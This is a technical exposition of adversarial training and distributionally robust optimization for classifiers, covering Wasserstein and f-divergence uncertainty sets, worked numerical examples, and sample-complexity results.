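For logistic regression, the worst input has a formula. Let the label $y$ be $-1$ or $1$, and let the classifier compute a score $w\cdot x+b$, whose sign is the predicted label. The margin $m = y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A change $\delta$ adds $y\,w\cdot\delta$ to the margin. With every pixel limited to $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is $\delta = -\epsilon\, y\operatorname{sign}(w)$, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Hence

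$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y) = \log\!\big(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1-m}\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, but their printed formula also multiplies $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ by $y$, which gives the right sign only when $y=1$.

Tiny changes can do so much damage because their effects add up across pixels. For an image of 1,000 pixels with a weight of size 0.05 on each, $\|w\|_1 = 50$, so changing each pixel by at most 0.03 can lower the margin by 1.5. If the margin was 1, it drops to −0.5, and the probability the classifier gives the correct label falls from 73% to 38%. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.03 at random, the margin would typically change by only about 0.05, because most of the changes would cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and its error rose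 to 99% under the worst change of 0.25 per pixel.

Random noise is therefore also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on MNIST images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel and another on a mix of clean and adversarial images. Under the one-step attack, the error was 86% to 90% after training with noise, depending on the kind of noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

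The formula resembles an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss, except that here the term lowers the margin inside the loss. When an example's margin is far above $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, its worst-case loss is close to zero and the term has little effect, whereas an L1 penalty keeps its full size however confident the classifier becomes.

### The uncertainty set behind adversarial training

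The $\infty$-Wasserstein distance gives a precise description of the uncertainty set that makes adversarial training a form of DRO. To define this distance, imagine turning $P$ into another distribution $Q$ by moving probability. A coupling $\pi$ is a plan for this: it states how much probability goes from each labeled input $(x,y)$ to each labeled input $(x',y')$. The length of a move is

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\ne y',\end{cases}$$

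so no plan with finite cost changes a label. The distance $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the longest move in the plan, ignoring moves of zero probability, when one picks the plan to make this longest move as short as possible. The claim is then

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Any $Q$ in the ball can be reached by a plan whose moves all have length at most $\epsilon$. Each piece of probability then ends at an altered version of its original input, within the budget and with the same label, so its loss is at most the maximum for that input. Averaging over the pieces shows that the left side cannot exceed the right. The two sides are equal because moving every input to its worst permitted version gives a distribution that lies in the ball and has exactly the expected loss on the right.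 The opponent can also divide one example among several altered versions, but this gains nothing, since an average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them.

The argument is complete for a finite training set and a continuous loss. With infinitely many inputs, one must also choose the worst versions so that together they form a proper distribution. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that definitions of adversarial risk differ in such details and that not all are rigorous. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, which covers both cross-entropy and the 0-1 loss. Kuhn and colleagues also derive it from the general theory of Wasserstein balls.

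### Sharing one budget among all inputs

Other Wasserstein distances limit the average move instead of the longest. The 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the root mean square length of the moves under the transport plan that minimizes it. A root mean square never exceeds the maximum, so the $W_2$ ball contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, and its robust risk is at least as high. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) therefore presented Wasserstein DRO as the broader method.

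An opponent can cause many more errors when the limit applies to the root mean square of the moves rather than to each move. Suppose a classifier is right on four equally likely inputs that lie 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 from its decision boundary. With a limit of 0.5 on each move, the opponent can push two of them across. With a limit of 0.5 on the root mean square, the squared moves may add up to 1. Pushing the three nearest inputs across uses only 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56, and the remainder is enough to move about 30% of the fourth input's probability across too. Small moves on the near inputs leave room for larger moves on the far ones. An efficient attack also leaves alone the images that the classifier already gets wrong. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces a loss for such attacks whose gradient is zero on those images.

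### A penalty in place of the budget

Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a price. Let $c(x,x_0)$ be the squared Euclidean distance between an altered input and its original, and let $W_c$ be the average cost under the cheapest plan, with label changes again infinitely expensive. The opponent pays $\gamma$ per unit of cost, and the problem separates into one search per example:

$$\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\gamma W_c(Q,P)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma], \qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y)=\sup_x\big\{\ell(\theta;x,y)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big\}.$$

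The penalty can make this search easy. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $L$, the loss curves upward by at most $L$ in any direction. The term $-\gamma c$ curves downward by $2\gamma$. Once $2\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the difference is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it quickly. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma > L$, for costs whose curvature is at least 1.)

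A logistic classifier with a single input, a weight of 2 and no offset shows how the opponent responds to a penalty on movement. Here $L=1$, so $\gamma=1$ is high enough. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the opponent moves each input toward the wrong side by a distance equal to the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label at the new position. For inputs at 0, 1 and 2, all with the label 1, the moves are about 0.84, 0.16 and 0.02, so the opponent barely moves an input that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. These moves raise the average loss from 0.28 to 0.68, with an average penalty of about 0.25.

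This yields a certificate. For any distribution $Q$ whose cost from $P$ is at most $r$, the unused budget $r - W_c(Q,P)$ is nonnegative, so adding $\gamma$ times that amount cannot lower the expected loss. It follows that

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma].$$

The bound holds for every $r$ and is exact when $r$ equals the opponent's cost. In the example, the expected loss is at most 0.68 for every distribution within an average cost of 0.25. The certificate also bounds the risk that adversarial training minimizes, because limiting the cost of each move to $r$ also limits the average cost to $r$.

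A certificate for the whole population, rather than a fixed set of examples, includes an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may make the bound too large to be practical in security-critical applications. They suggest applying the inequality directly to the test examples, which avoids the term. In either case, the certificate bounds the expected surrogate loss and doesn't guarantee that any particular image keeps its label.

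The guarantee also requires a loss that is smooth in the input. ReLU networks fail this condition, but networks with smoother units, such as sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs), can meet it. For those that do, Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent approaches a point where the gradient of the penalized objective is small, at the usual rate for nonconvex problems. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) studies the same kind of objective and proves that a worst-case distribution exists. Moving each example to its own worst point produces this distribution, and no other plan reaches it at a lower transport cost.

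Sinha and colleagues trained an ELU network on MNIST with a penalty for moving inputs that made the search objective strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Under imperceptible attacks, the network matched or beat networks from other adversarial training methods, but it did worse under large attacks. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as for the other methods. Protection against large changes requires a low penalty, at which the search objective no longer has a single peak and the method becomes a heuristic like PGD.

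### Recent training with Wasserstein balls

Another drawback of a fixed penalty is that the developer does not know in advance which budget it corresponds to. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore set a $W_2$ budget directly and divide it among the images by a first-order approximation. The algorithm changes each image in proportion to the sum of its absolute input gradients, so images with a steeper loss change more. The right proportions depend on the whole training set, so it estimates them from a random 10% of the set before each batch.

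They used this method to fine-tune five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for at most 20 epochs (passes over the data), using only the original CIFAR-10 images. The table shows their best result for each network. The budget is 8/255 throughout, but it limits the change to each image separately in the third column and the root mean square change in the last.

| Extra data in the original training | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, limit per image | Robust accuracy, $W_2$ limit |
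|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| None | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| External photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Before fine-tuning, these networks' robust accuracy was 14 to 18 points lower under the shared-budget attack than under the ordinary attack, which limits the change to each image separately. Robustness to the ordinary attack therefore carries over only partly to the stronger one. Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy under the shared-budget attack for all five networks. Under the ordinary attack, it raised robust accuracy for the two networks trained only on the original images and lowered it for the other three. Bai and colleagues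 attribute these losses to fine-tuning on a small dataset after training on a much larger one. Accuracy on unaltered images fell for every network.

*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) keeps the separate limit for each input but softens the maximum. The adversary spreads each input over the whole permitted region, with more weight on versions that have a high loss, instead of moving it to the single worst version. An f-divergence limits how far this distribution departs from uniform. The method uses the same mathematics as f-divergence DRO, but it weights the possible versions of each input and leaves each training example's total weight unchanged.

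### Changes that each opponent cannot make

An f-divergence opponent can only reweight the training examples, so it cannot cover a photograph with slightly altered pixels at any radius, unless that altered photograph is already in the training data. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe f-divergences as effective for a fixed support (the set of possible inputs) and Wasserstein balls as a way to cover unseen inputs.

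The true population, unlike the training set, contains a continuum of photographs, so reweighting it could in principle imitate small alterations, but the radius needed grows extremely fast with the number of pixels. Suppose that the $k$ pixel values are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the opponent shifts them all by $\epsilon$. The chi-square divergence of the shifted distribution from the original is $e^{k\epsilon^2}-1$. For a shift of 0.1, this is about 0.01 with one pixel value and about $2\times10^{13}$ with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

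Conversely, the opponent in adversarial training cannot change how much probability each label carries, because no permitted move changes a label. If 5% of the training slides show a tumor but 30% of a specialist clinic's slides do, no perturbation budget covers the change, while a chi-square ball with a radius of about 1.3 does. The opponent also cannot change the share of any group of inputs that lies further than $\epsilon$ from all others with the same label. With a budget of a few brightness levels, it cannot replace the water behind a duck with a forest, so waterbirds on land remain at about 1.2% of the Waterbirds dataset.

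A budget large enough to repaint backgrounds would remove this limitation within each label, but it would also allow images that nobody could classify. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image uniform gray.

Given these limits, the only distribution that both methods guard against is the original one, $P$, if any two different training inputs with the same label lie more than $\epsilon$ apart. A distribution $Q$ in both uncertainty sets must be a reweighting of the training examples, so it places all its probability on training inputs. It must also arise from moving inputs by at most $\epsilon$ without changing their labels. No such move takes a training input to a different one with the same label, so $Q$ equals $P$.

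### Two small cases

Low risk under one opponent does not guarantee low risk under the other, as two cases with a single number $x$ as the input show. Both use the 0-1 loss and a threshold classifier, which predicts 1 when $x$ exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise.

In the first case, half of the probability lies at $x=-1$ with label −1 and half at $x=1$ with label 1. Thresholds of 0 and 0.9 both classify the two points correctly. Every loss is zero, so every reweighting has zero expected loss, and the chi-square robust risk is zero at any radius for both thresholds. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.5, the points stay on their own sides of the threshold at 0. With the threshold at 0.9, the attacker can move the right-hand point to 0.5, where the classifier labels it −1, and the error rises to 50%. Cross-entropy would break the exact tie in chi-square robust risk, but a steep enough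 logistic classifier with its boundary at 0.9 still brings both losses arbitrarily close to zero.

The second case moves 5% of the probability from these two points to $x=-3$ and $x=3$, split equally, with the labels reversed so that the point at −3 has label 1. The threshold at 0 misclassifies only this minority, so the error is 5%. An attack of size 0.5 changes no prediction, so the error under attack is also 5%. The error within the minority is 100%, but the minority has a weight of only one-twentieth in the average that adversarial training minimizes. The chi-square risk gives it more weight. The losses have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the robust risk is about 27% at a radius of 1. It reaches 100% at a radius of 19, the smallest at which the ball includes a population made up only of the minority.

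In the second case, a more flexible classifier with extra boundaries at −2 and 2 would meet both aims, because it would classify all four points correctly with or without the attack. The aims conflict if the minority moves to $x=-1.4$ and $x=1.4$, where each minority point is 0.4 away from a majority point with the opposite label. A classifier that gets all four points right has zero risk under any reweighting, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move each point onto its neighbor and cause an error every time. Adversarial training selects the threshold at 0, which misclassifies the minority but keeps the error under attack at 5%.

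| Data and classifier | Ordinary error | Chi-square robust risk, radius 1 | Error under attack, $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minority, threshold 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No minority, threshold 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Minority at ±3, threshold 0 | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| Minority at ±1.4, threshold 0 | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| Minority at ±1.4, all four points right | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### The penalties at small budgets

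When the opponent is weak, each method amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty, and the two penalties measure different properties of the classifier. For a small chi-square ball, the penalty is the familiar multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. For adversarial training, replace the loss near each input with its linear approximation. The best change within a max-norm budget then adds $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute input gradients:

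$$\underbrace{\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho}\,s}_{\text{chi-square}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\bar\ell+\epsilon\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_x\ell_i\big\|_1}_{\text{adversarial, to first order}}$$

The chi-square penalty depends on how much the losses differ between examples, while the adversarial penalty depends on how steeply each loss rises around its own input. Bai and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of the adversarial formula. For a $W_2$ ball, the root mean square of the gradient norms replaces their average, so a few inputs with very steep losses count for more. Wang and colleagues obtain the same average gradient norm when their softening is weak. When it is strong, the variance of the loss change over random directions around one input appears instead, whereas chi-square training penalizes the variance of losses across examples.

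Either penalty can be zero while the other is not. A logistic classifier with weight 1 has a loss of 0.313 at each of the two points from the first case, −1 and 1. The standard deviation of the losses is therefore zero, and the chi-square risk stays at 0.313 for every radius. The input gradient, however, has size 0.27 at both points, and an attack of size 0.5 raises the average loss to 0.474. The linear approximation gives 0.448.

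The opposite case is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives label 1 a probability of 95%, on data where 95% of the labels are 1. Its input gradient is zero everywhere, so no attack of any size can raise its loss. But its loss is about 0.05 on the common label and 3.0 on the rare one, so shifting weight to the rare label raises the expected loss. Within a chi-square radius of 0.25, it can rise from 0.20 to as much as 0.52.

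## Why f-divergence robustness can return the ordinary classifier

The chi-square penalty grows with the spread of the losses across examples. The 0-1 loss takes only the values 0 and 1, so for a classifier with error rate $p$ the losses have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. As long as no example's weight reaches zero, the robust risk is $p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, which depends on the classifier only through its error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that the robust risk depends only on the error rate for f-divergences in general, and that f-divergence DRO can therefore end with the classifier that ordinary training aims for.

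### Robust error as a function of ordinary error

Under the 0-1 loss, the expected loss under $Q$ is the probability $q$ that $Q$ gives to the misclassified examples. If the opponent gives these examples unequal weights, replacing each weight with their average leaves $q$ unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, cannot increase the divergence (Jensen's inequality). The same holds for the correctly classified examples. The opponent can therefore do as well with only two weights, $q/p$ on every misclassified example and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ on every correctly classified one. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) give this argument for any convex $f$ in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*.

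Suppose a classifier gets five of 100 training examples wrong. An opponent who puts a weight of 10 on one error and 4 on each of the others raises the error rate to 26%, at a chi-square divergence of about 1.22. Putting a weight of 5.2 on each of the five errors gives the same error rate at a divergence of only about 0.93. A radius of 1 therefore excludes the unequal weighting, but an opponent who weights the errors equally can still raise the error rate further.

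With two weights, the opponent's problem has a single unknown:

$$\max\Big\{q\in[p,1]\;:\;p\,f\!\Big(\frac{q}{p}\Big)+(1-p)\,f\!\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

For the chi-square divergence, the left side of the constraint simplifies to $(q-p)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, so the robust error is

$$\begin{cases}p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)} & \text{if } p<\dfrac{1}{1+\rho},\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } p\ge\dfrac{1}{1+\rho}.\end{cases}$$

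This function is the error-inflation map. The last column of the table uses the radius that the nature reserve's shift requires.

| Ordinary error | Robust error, radius 0.25 | Robust error, radius 1 | Robust error, radius 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| 5% | 16% | 27% | 53% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 76% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Each column keeps the order of the error rates, and this is true for f-divergences generally. Take two classifiers with error rates $p<p'$, and let $q<1$ be the robust error of the first. If $p'$ is at least $q$, the robust error of the second exceeds $q$, because any positive radius lets the opponent raise an error rate that is below 100%. If $p'$ lies between $p$ and $q$, the opponent can reach $q$ from $p'$ with less divergence than from $p$, because an f-divergence is convex in the pair of distributions and zero when they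 are equal, so it shrinks as the starting point moves toward $q$. The opponent can use the remaining radius to raise the second classifier's error above $q$.

Hu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, as long as the robust risk stays below 1, one classifier has a lower robust 0-1 risk than another exactly when it has a lower error rate. The theorem applies to any number of classes, and to the training set as well as the population. So a developer who chooses a regularization strength by the robust error on held-out data will choose the one with the lowest ordinary error.

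The exception is saturation, which begins when the error rate reaches $1/(1+\rho)$. The opponent can then put all the weight on the errors, so every classifier at or above this rate has a robust risk of 1. At the reserve's radius of 4.9, this rate is about 17%. If even the best available classifier is that inaccurate, every classifier minimizes the robust risk, including those with more errors than the best one. The classifier with the fewest errors is still a minimizer, so ERM with the 0-1 loss always solves the robust problem too.

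Theorem 1 implies that the most accurate classifier is already the best defense against the full set of reweightings, but the full set may be the wrong one to defend against. Suppose one Waterbirds classifier misclassifies only the 56 waterbirds on land, and another misclassifies only 56 landbirds on land. Both have an error rate of 1.2% and a robust error of about 25% at radius 4.9. At the reserve, where a quarter of the photographs show waterbirds on land, the first would misclassify 25% of the photographs and the second about 0.9%. The robust 0-1 risk doesn't distinguish the two classifiers because it evaluates each one under the reweighting that harms it most.

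### Surrogate losses with an unrestricted model

In practice, developers train on a surrogate loss, and the opponent then gives a confident mistake more weight than a narrow one, a case that Theorem 1 does not cover. Theorem 2 covers it for an idealized learner that knows the training distribution exactly and can choose any measurable function of the input.

The theorem requires a classification-calibrated surrogate loss, meaning that minimizing it over all functions yields the classifier with the lowest possible error rate. That classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, predicts the most likely label at every input. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss are both calibrated. The theorem also requires a differentiable $f$ and a loss that treats the labels symmetrically. Under these conditions, the solution of the robust problem predicts the same labels as the Bayes classifier of the training distribution.

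The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that label $a$ is the most likely label at some input under the training distribution, but the robust classifier predicts $b$. By Danskin's theorem, this classifier minimizes the expected loss under the worst-case weights, so with a calibrated loss, $b$ must be more likely than $a$ after the reweighting. This requires the opponent to have given $b$ more weight than $a$. But because the classifier predicts $b$, its loss is lower on $b$ than on $a$, so moving a little weight from $b$ to $a$ would raise the expected loss. It would also bring the two weights closer together, which does not increase the divergence. The weights therefore cannot have been the worst case.

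The conclusion may not hold at inputs to which the opponent gives zero weight, because the robust objective does not constrain the classifier there. Hu and colleagues show that at least one solution agrees with the Bayes classifier at these inputs too. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a bounded loss, no weight is zero, so every solution agrees with the Bayes classifier.

A simple example shows what robust training does change. Suppose the input carries no information and 80% of the labels are positive, so the model can do no better than give every example the same score $z$. It predicts the positive label when $z>0$. With the logistic loss, ERM picks $z=\log 4\approx1.39$, a predicted probability of 80% for the positive label.

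At a chi-square radius of 0.25, the opponent can raise the share of negative labels from 20% to $0.2+\sqrt{0.25\times0.16}=0.4$. It does so whenever the score is positive, because negative examples then have the higher loss. The best score for a population with 60% positive labels is $z=\log 1.5\approx0.41$. Since this score is also positive, the same weights remain the opponent's best response, and the score is the robust optimum.

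| | ERM | Chi-square, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Probability of the positive label | 80% | 60% |
| Average logistic loss | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Worst-case logistic loss | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Worst-case error rate | 40% | 40% |

Robust training lowers the worst-case logistic loss by making the model less confident. This has some value to a user who relies on the probabilities, but it does not change the predicted labels. A larger radius does not reverse them either. From a radius of about 0.56, the best score is exactly zero, which is a tie between the labels. The score never becomes negative, because the positive examples would then have the higher loss and the opponent would shift its weight to them.

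### A steeper loss with the same solution

Real training uses a finite dataset and a limited model, such as a linear classifier or a network of fixed size. Theorem 3 applies to this setting when the model outputs a single score, as in classification with two labels. Its central notion is a steeper loss, which one obtains from the original by multiplying its slope by a factor that grows with the loss:

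$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial z}=h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z},\qquad h \text{ nonnegative, nondecreasing and not constant.}$$

Suppose robust training has stopped at parameters $\theta^*$ where the gradient of the robust risk is zero. That gradient is the average of the individual loss gradients under the worst-case weights. One can always choose these weights so that each example's weight is a nondecreasing function of its loss, and this function can serve as $h$. The new loss, whose derivative with respect to the old loss is $h$, then has an unweighted average gradient at $\theta^*$ equal to the weighted gradient of the old loss, so it is also zero. The parameters $\theta^*$ are therefore also a stationary point of ordinary training on a steeper loss.

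The weight formula for each common divergence determines this loss. For a chi-square ball, it is proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, the squared excess of the original loss $\ell$ over the cutoff $\eta$. In the example with 80% positive labels, the cutoff is about 0.27, and minimizing the plain average of $(\ell-0.27)_+^2$ gives the same score of 0.41.

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the steeper loss is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. With the logistic loss, $\lambda=1$ and margin $m$, this exponential equals $1+e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. When the penalty $\lambda$ is fixed, the whole objective is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. Kullback-Leibler robust training with the logistic loss at $\lambda=1$ is therefore the same problem as ordinary training with the exponential loss.

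Hu and colleagues also prove that the steeper loss is convex and calibrated if the original surrogate is convex, calibrated and a function of the margin, and if an example on the decision boundary would get positive weight. Kullback-Leibler weights always meet the second condition. For the logistic loss under a chi-square ball, that condition fails when the cutoff reaches $\log 2\approx0.69$, the loss of an example on the boundary. No correctly classified example then has any weight.

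They conclude from this that robust training, like ERM, is designed to find the best classifier for the training distribution. They add that the steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, so it may do more harm than good in classification. In regression, the same loss can be used for training and testing, so the steeper loss can give real robustness as measured by that loss, although outliers remain a problem.

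### How far the result reaches

Theorem 3 is weaker than it may appear. The steeper loss depends on the training data and on the solution itself, because finding the cutoff $\eta$ requires solving the robust problem. The proof uses little about f-divergences except that the weights rise with the loss, so it would also cover any other scheme with this property. The theorem also compares robust training with ordinary training on the steeper loss, so it doesn't imply that the result matches ordinary training on the original loss.

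Two calibrated losses are guaranteed to give the same decisions only when the model is unrestricted. For example, a classifier with score $x-t$ has only one parameter, the threshold $t$. If 90% of the data lie at $x=0$ with label 1 and the other 10% lie at $x=-1$ with label −1, ordinary training with the logistic loss sets the threshold at about −2.34. The classifier then labels every example 1 and has an error rate of 10%.

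At a chi-square radius of 1, the opponent raises the share of the rare label to 40%, and the best threshold moves to about −0.83. The threshold now lies between the two points, so the classifier makes no errors. If the rare label later made up 40% of the data, the ordinary classifier would misclassify 40% of the data, while the robust one would make no errors. This is compatible with Theorem 1, because a classifier without errors minimizes both the ordinary and the robust 0-1 risk. Ordinary training missed that classifier because it used the logistic loss, and the reweighting corrected this. The result is also compatible with Theorem 3, because ordinary training on the squared excess loss would find the same threshold.

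The example depends on the restriction, because ordinary training would also separate the two points if it could change the slope of the score. A different boundary is also not necessarily better. When Hu and colleagues trained linear models, the average error rate was usually higher after f-divergence DRO than after ERM.

The theorems show that f-divergence robust training cannot improve worst-case 0-1 risk if the optimizer is perfect, or if the learner is unrestricted and knows the distribution. Only experiments can show whether it produces a more useful classifier when a limited model is trained on a surrogate loss. Hu and colleagues attribute the return to the ordinary classifier to the mismatch between training and test losses, and to the opponent's ability to choose each example's weight separately. They propose making all examples in a group share one weight.

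### Why altered inputs do not cause the same collapse

The proof of Theorem 1 works because an f-divergence takes no account of where the errors lie. Any two sets of errors with the same probability are interchangeable to an opponent who can only reweight. For an opponent who moves inputs, the position of the errors matters. Under a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, a classifier fails on an example if it assigns a wrong label to any permitted version of the input. The worst-case 0-1 risk is then

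$$p\;+\;\Pr\big(x \text{ has the right label, but some } x+\delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \text{ does not}\big).$$

The added term is the share of correctly classified inputs that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to move them across it. The ordinary error rate doesn't determine this share. In the earlier one-dimensional cases, two thresholds that made no ordinary errors had different error rates under attack, and a classifier that made no ordinary errors did worse under attack than one that made some.

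For this reason, a minimizer of the ordinary 0-1 risk need not minimize the adversarial 0-1 risk, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore have different adversarial 0-1 risks, although their worst-case 0-1 risks under f-divergence DRO are always equal. In practice, adversarial training also uses a surrogate loss, so the usual gap between surrogate loss and error rate remains.

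### The cost in training examples

Robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning even when the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one in the f-divergence sense, because the error-inflation map is very steep near zero. At a chi-square radius of 1, a rise in the ordinary error from 0% to 0.01% raises the robust error from 0% to about 1%. The same rise from 10% to 10.01% adds only about 0.02 percentage points. Guaranteeing a small robust error can therefore require knowing a very small ordinary error precisely.

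This also causes the slow rates that Duchi and Namkoong proved for Cressie-Read divergences of low order. Part of their lower bound uses a loss that is usually zero but occasionally large. In the chi-square case, for example, an error with probability $1/(4n)$ has a 78% chance of not occurring among $n$ training examples, yet it makes the robust error about $\sqrt{\rho/(4n)}$. With 10,000 examples and a radius of $\rho = 1$, this is 0.5%.

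These rates are for the hardest distributions. Duchi and Namkoong also show that for a fixed distribution, under suitable smoothness conditions, the trained parameters converge to their limit at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

Their bounds apply to bounded losses in general, including surrogates. For the 0-1 loss, the sample complexity is the number of examples needed to learn a classifier whose robust risk is, with high probability and for any distribution, within $\tau$ of the best in a given class. It depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $V$ of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. It also depends on whether the class is assumed to contain a classifier with no errors.

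Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Sample Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning under chi-square divergence*, gave the first bounds of this kind for chi-square balls. As Aigner-Horev and colleagues restate them, these bounds left a wide gap between the number of examples that suffices and the number every method needs. Aigner-Horev and colleagues closed the gap up to logarithmic factors in August 2026. The table shows how the number of examples grows as $\tau$ shrinks, with the radius fixed and constants and logarithms omitted.

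| | A classifier without errors exists | No such assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $V/\tau$ | $V/\tau^2$ |
| Chi-square, lower bound from 2023 | $V/\tau$ | $V/\tau^2$ |
| Chi-square, upper bound from 2023 | $V/\tau^2$ | $V/\tau^4$ |
| Chi-square, rate from 2026 | $V/\tau^2$ | $V/\tau^2$ |

The error-inflation map explains both entries in the last row. If a perfect classifier exists, ERM finds a classifier with no training errors, whose true error rate is at most of order $V/n$. The map turns this into a robust error of about $\sqrt{\rho V/n}$, so reaching $\tau$ takes on the order of $\rho V/\tau^2$ examples. At a radius of 1, for example, a robust error of 1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.01%, which takes roughly 100 times as many examples as an ordinary error of 1%. If the radius is smaller than $\tau$, the ordinary rate of $V/\tau$ applies.

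Without the assumption, the best classifier may have an error rate $p$ well above zero. The training set then estimates error rates near $p$ to within about $\sqrt{pV/n}$. The slope of the map at a small $p$ is about $1+\tfrac12\sqrt{\rho/p}$. The error in the robust risk is about the product of the two, $\sqrt{pV/n}+\tfrac12\sqrt{\rho V/n}$. The map is steep only where the estimate is precise, and $p$ cancels in the second term. The power of $\tau$ therefore stays at 2, and the number of examples grows by a factor of about $1+\rho$. According to Aigner-Horev and colleagues, the upper bound of Zhou and Liu matches a cruder calculation that treats the map as a plain square root at every error rate. That calculation loses the cancellation and gives the fourth power of $\tau$.

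For a general order $k>1$, with $k_*=k/(k-1)$, the power of $1/\tau$ is $k_*$ if a perfect classifier exists and the larger of $k_*$ and 2 otherwise. At $k=1.5$ the power is 3 in both cases. ERM attains all these rates up to logarithmic factors, because every minimizer of the training error also minimizes the robust training error. A developer who can minimize the 0-1 loss itself therefore needs more data, but no new training objective, to protect against reweighting. The result does not cover networks trained on cross-entropy, because this training may not minimize the number of training errors. The bounds also give no useful guarantee when $V$ exceeds the number of training examples, which can happen for large networks.

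These results don't cover the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it can inflate rare errors much more. At a radius of 1, an error with probability one in a million can reach about 9.5% under a Kullback-Leibler ball, compared with 0.1% under a chi-square ball. As $p$ approaches zero, the inflated error falls only as $\rho/\log(1/p)$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues suggest that the number of examples may then grow faster than any power of $1/\tau$, but leave the correct rate as an open problem.

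## From weights on single examples to the risk of groups

f-divergence DRO can return the ordinary classifier because the opponent may choose every example's weight separately. The same freedom helps when a developer worries about groups that nobody has recorded. The opponent can put extra weight on exactly the members of any one group, so a low robust risk also limits that group's average loss, provided that the uncertainty set is large enough for a group of its size.

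### The worst-off share of the population

Suppose a group with distribution $Q$ makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, and the rest has distribution $Q'$. Then the population distribution is $P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)Q'$. The last term cannot be negative, so $\alpha Q$ is at most $P$ everywhere, and the weight $r = dQ/dP$ on each example is at most $1/\alpha$. For a group with a share of 20%, no example has a weight above 5. Conversely, if the weights of some $Q$ never exceed $1/\alpha$, then $(P-\alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ is a probability distribution that can serve as the rest of the population, so $Q$ is a subpopulation of share $\alpha$.

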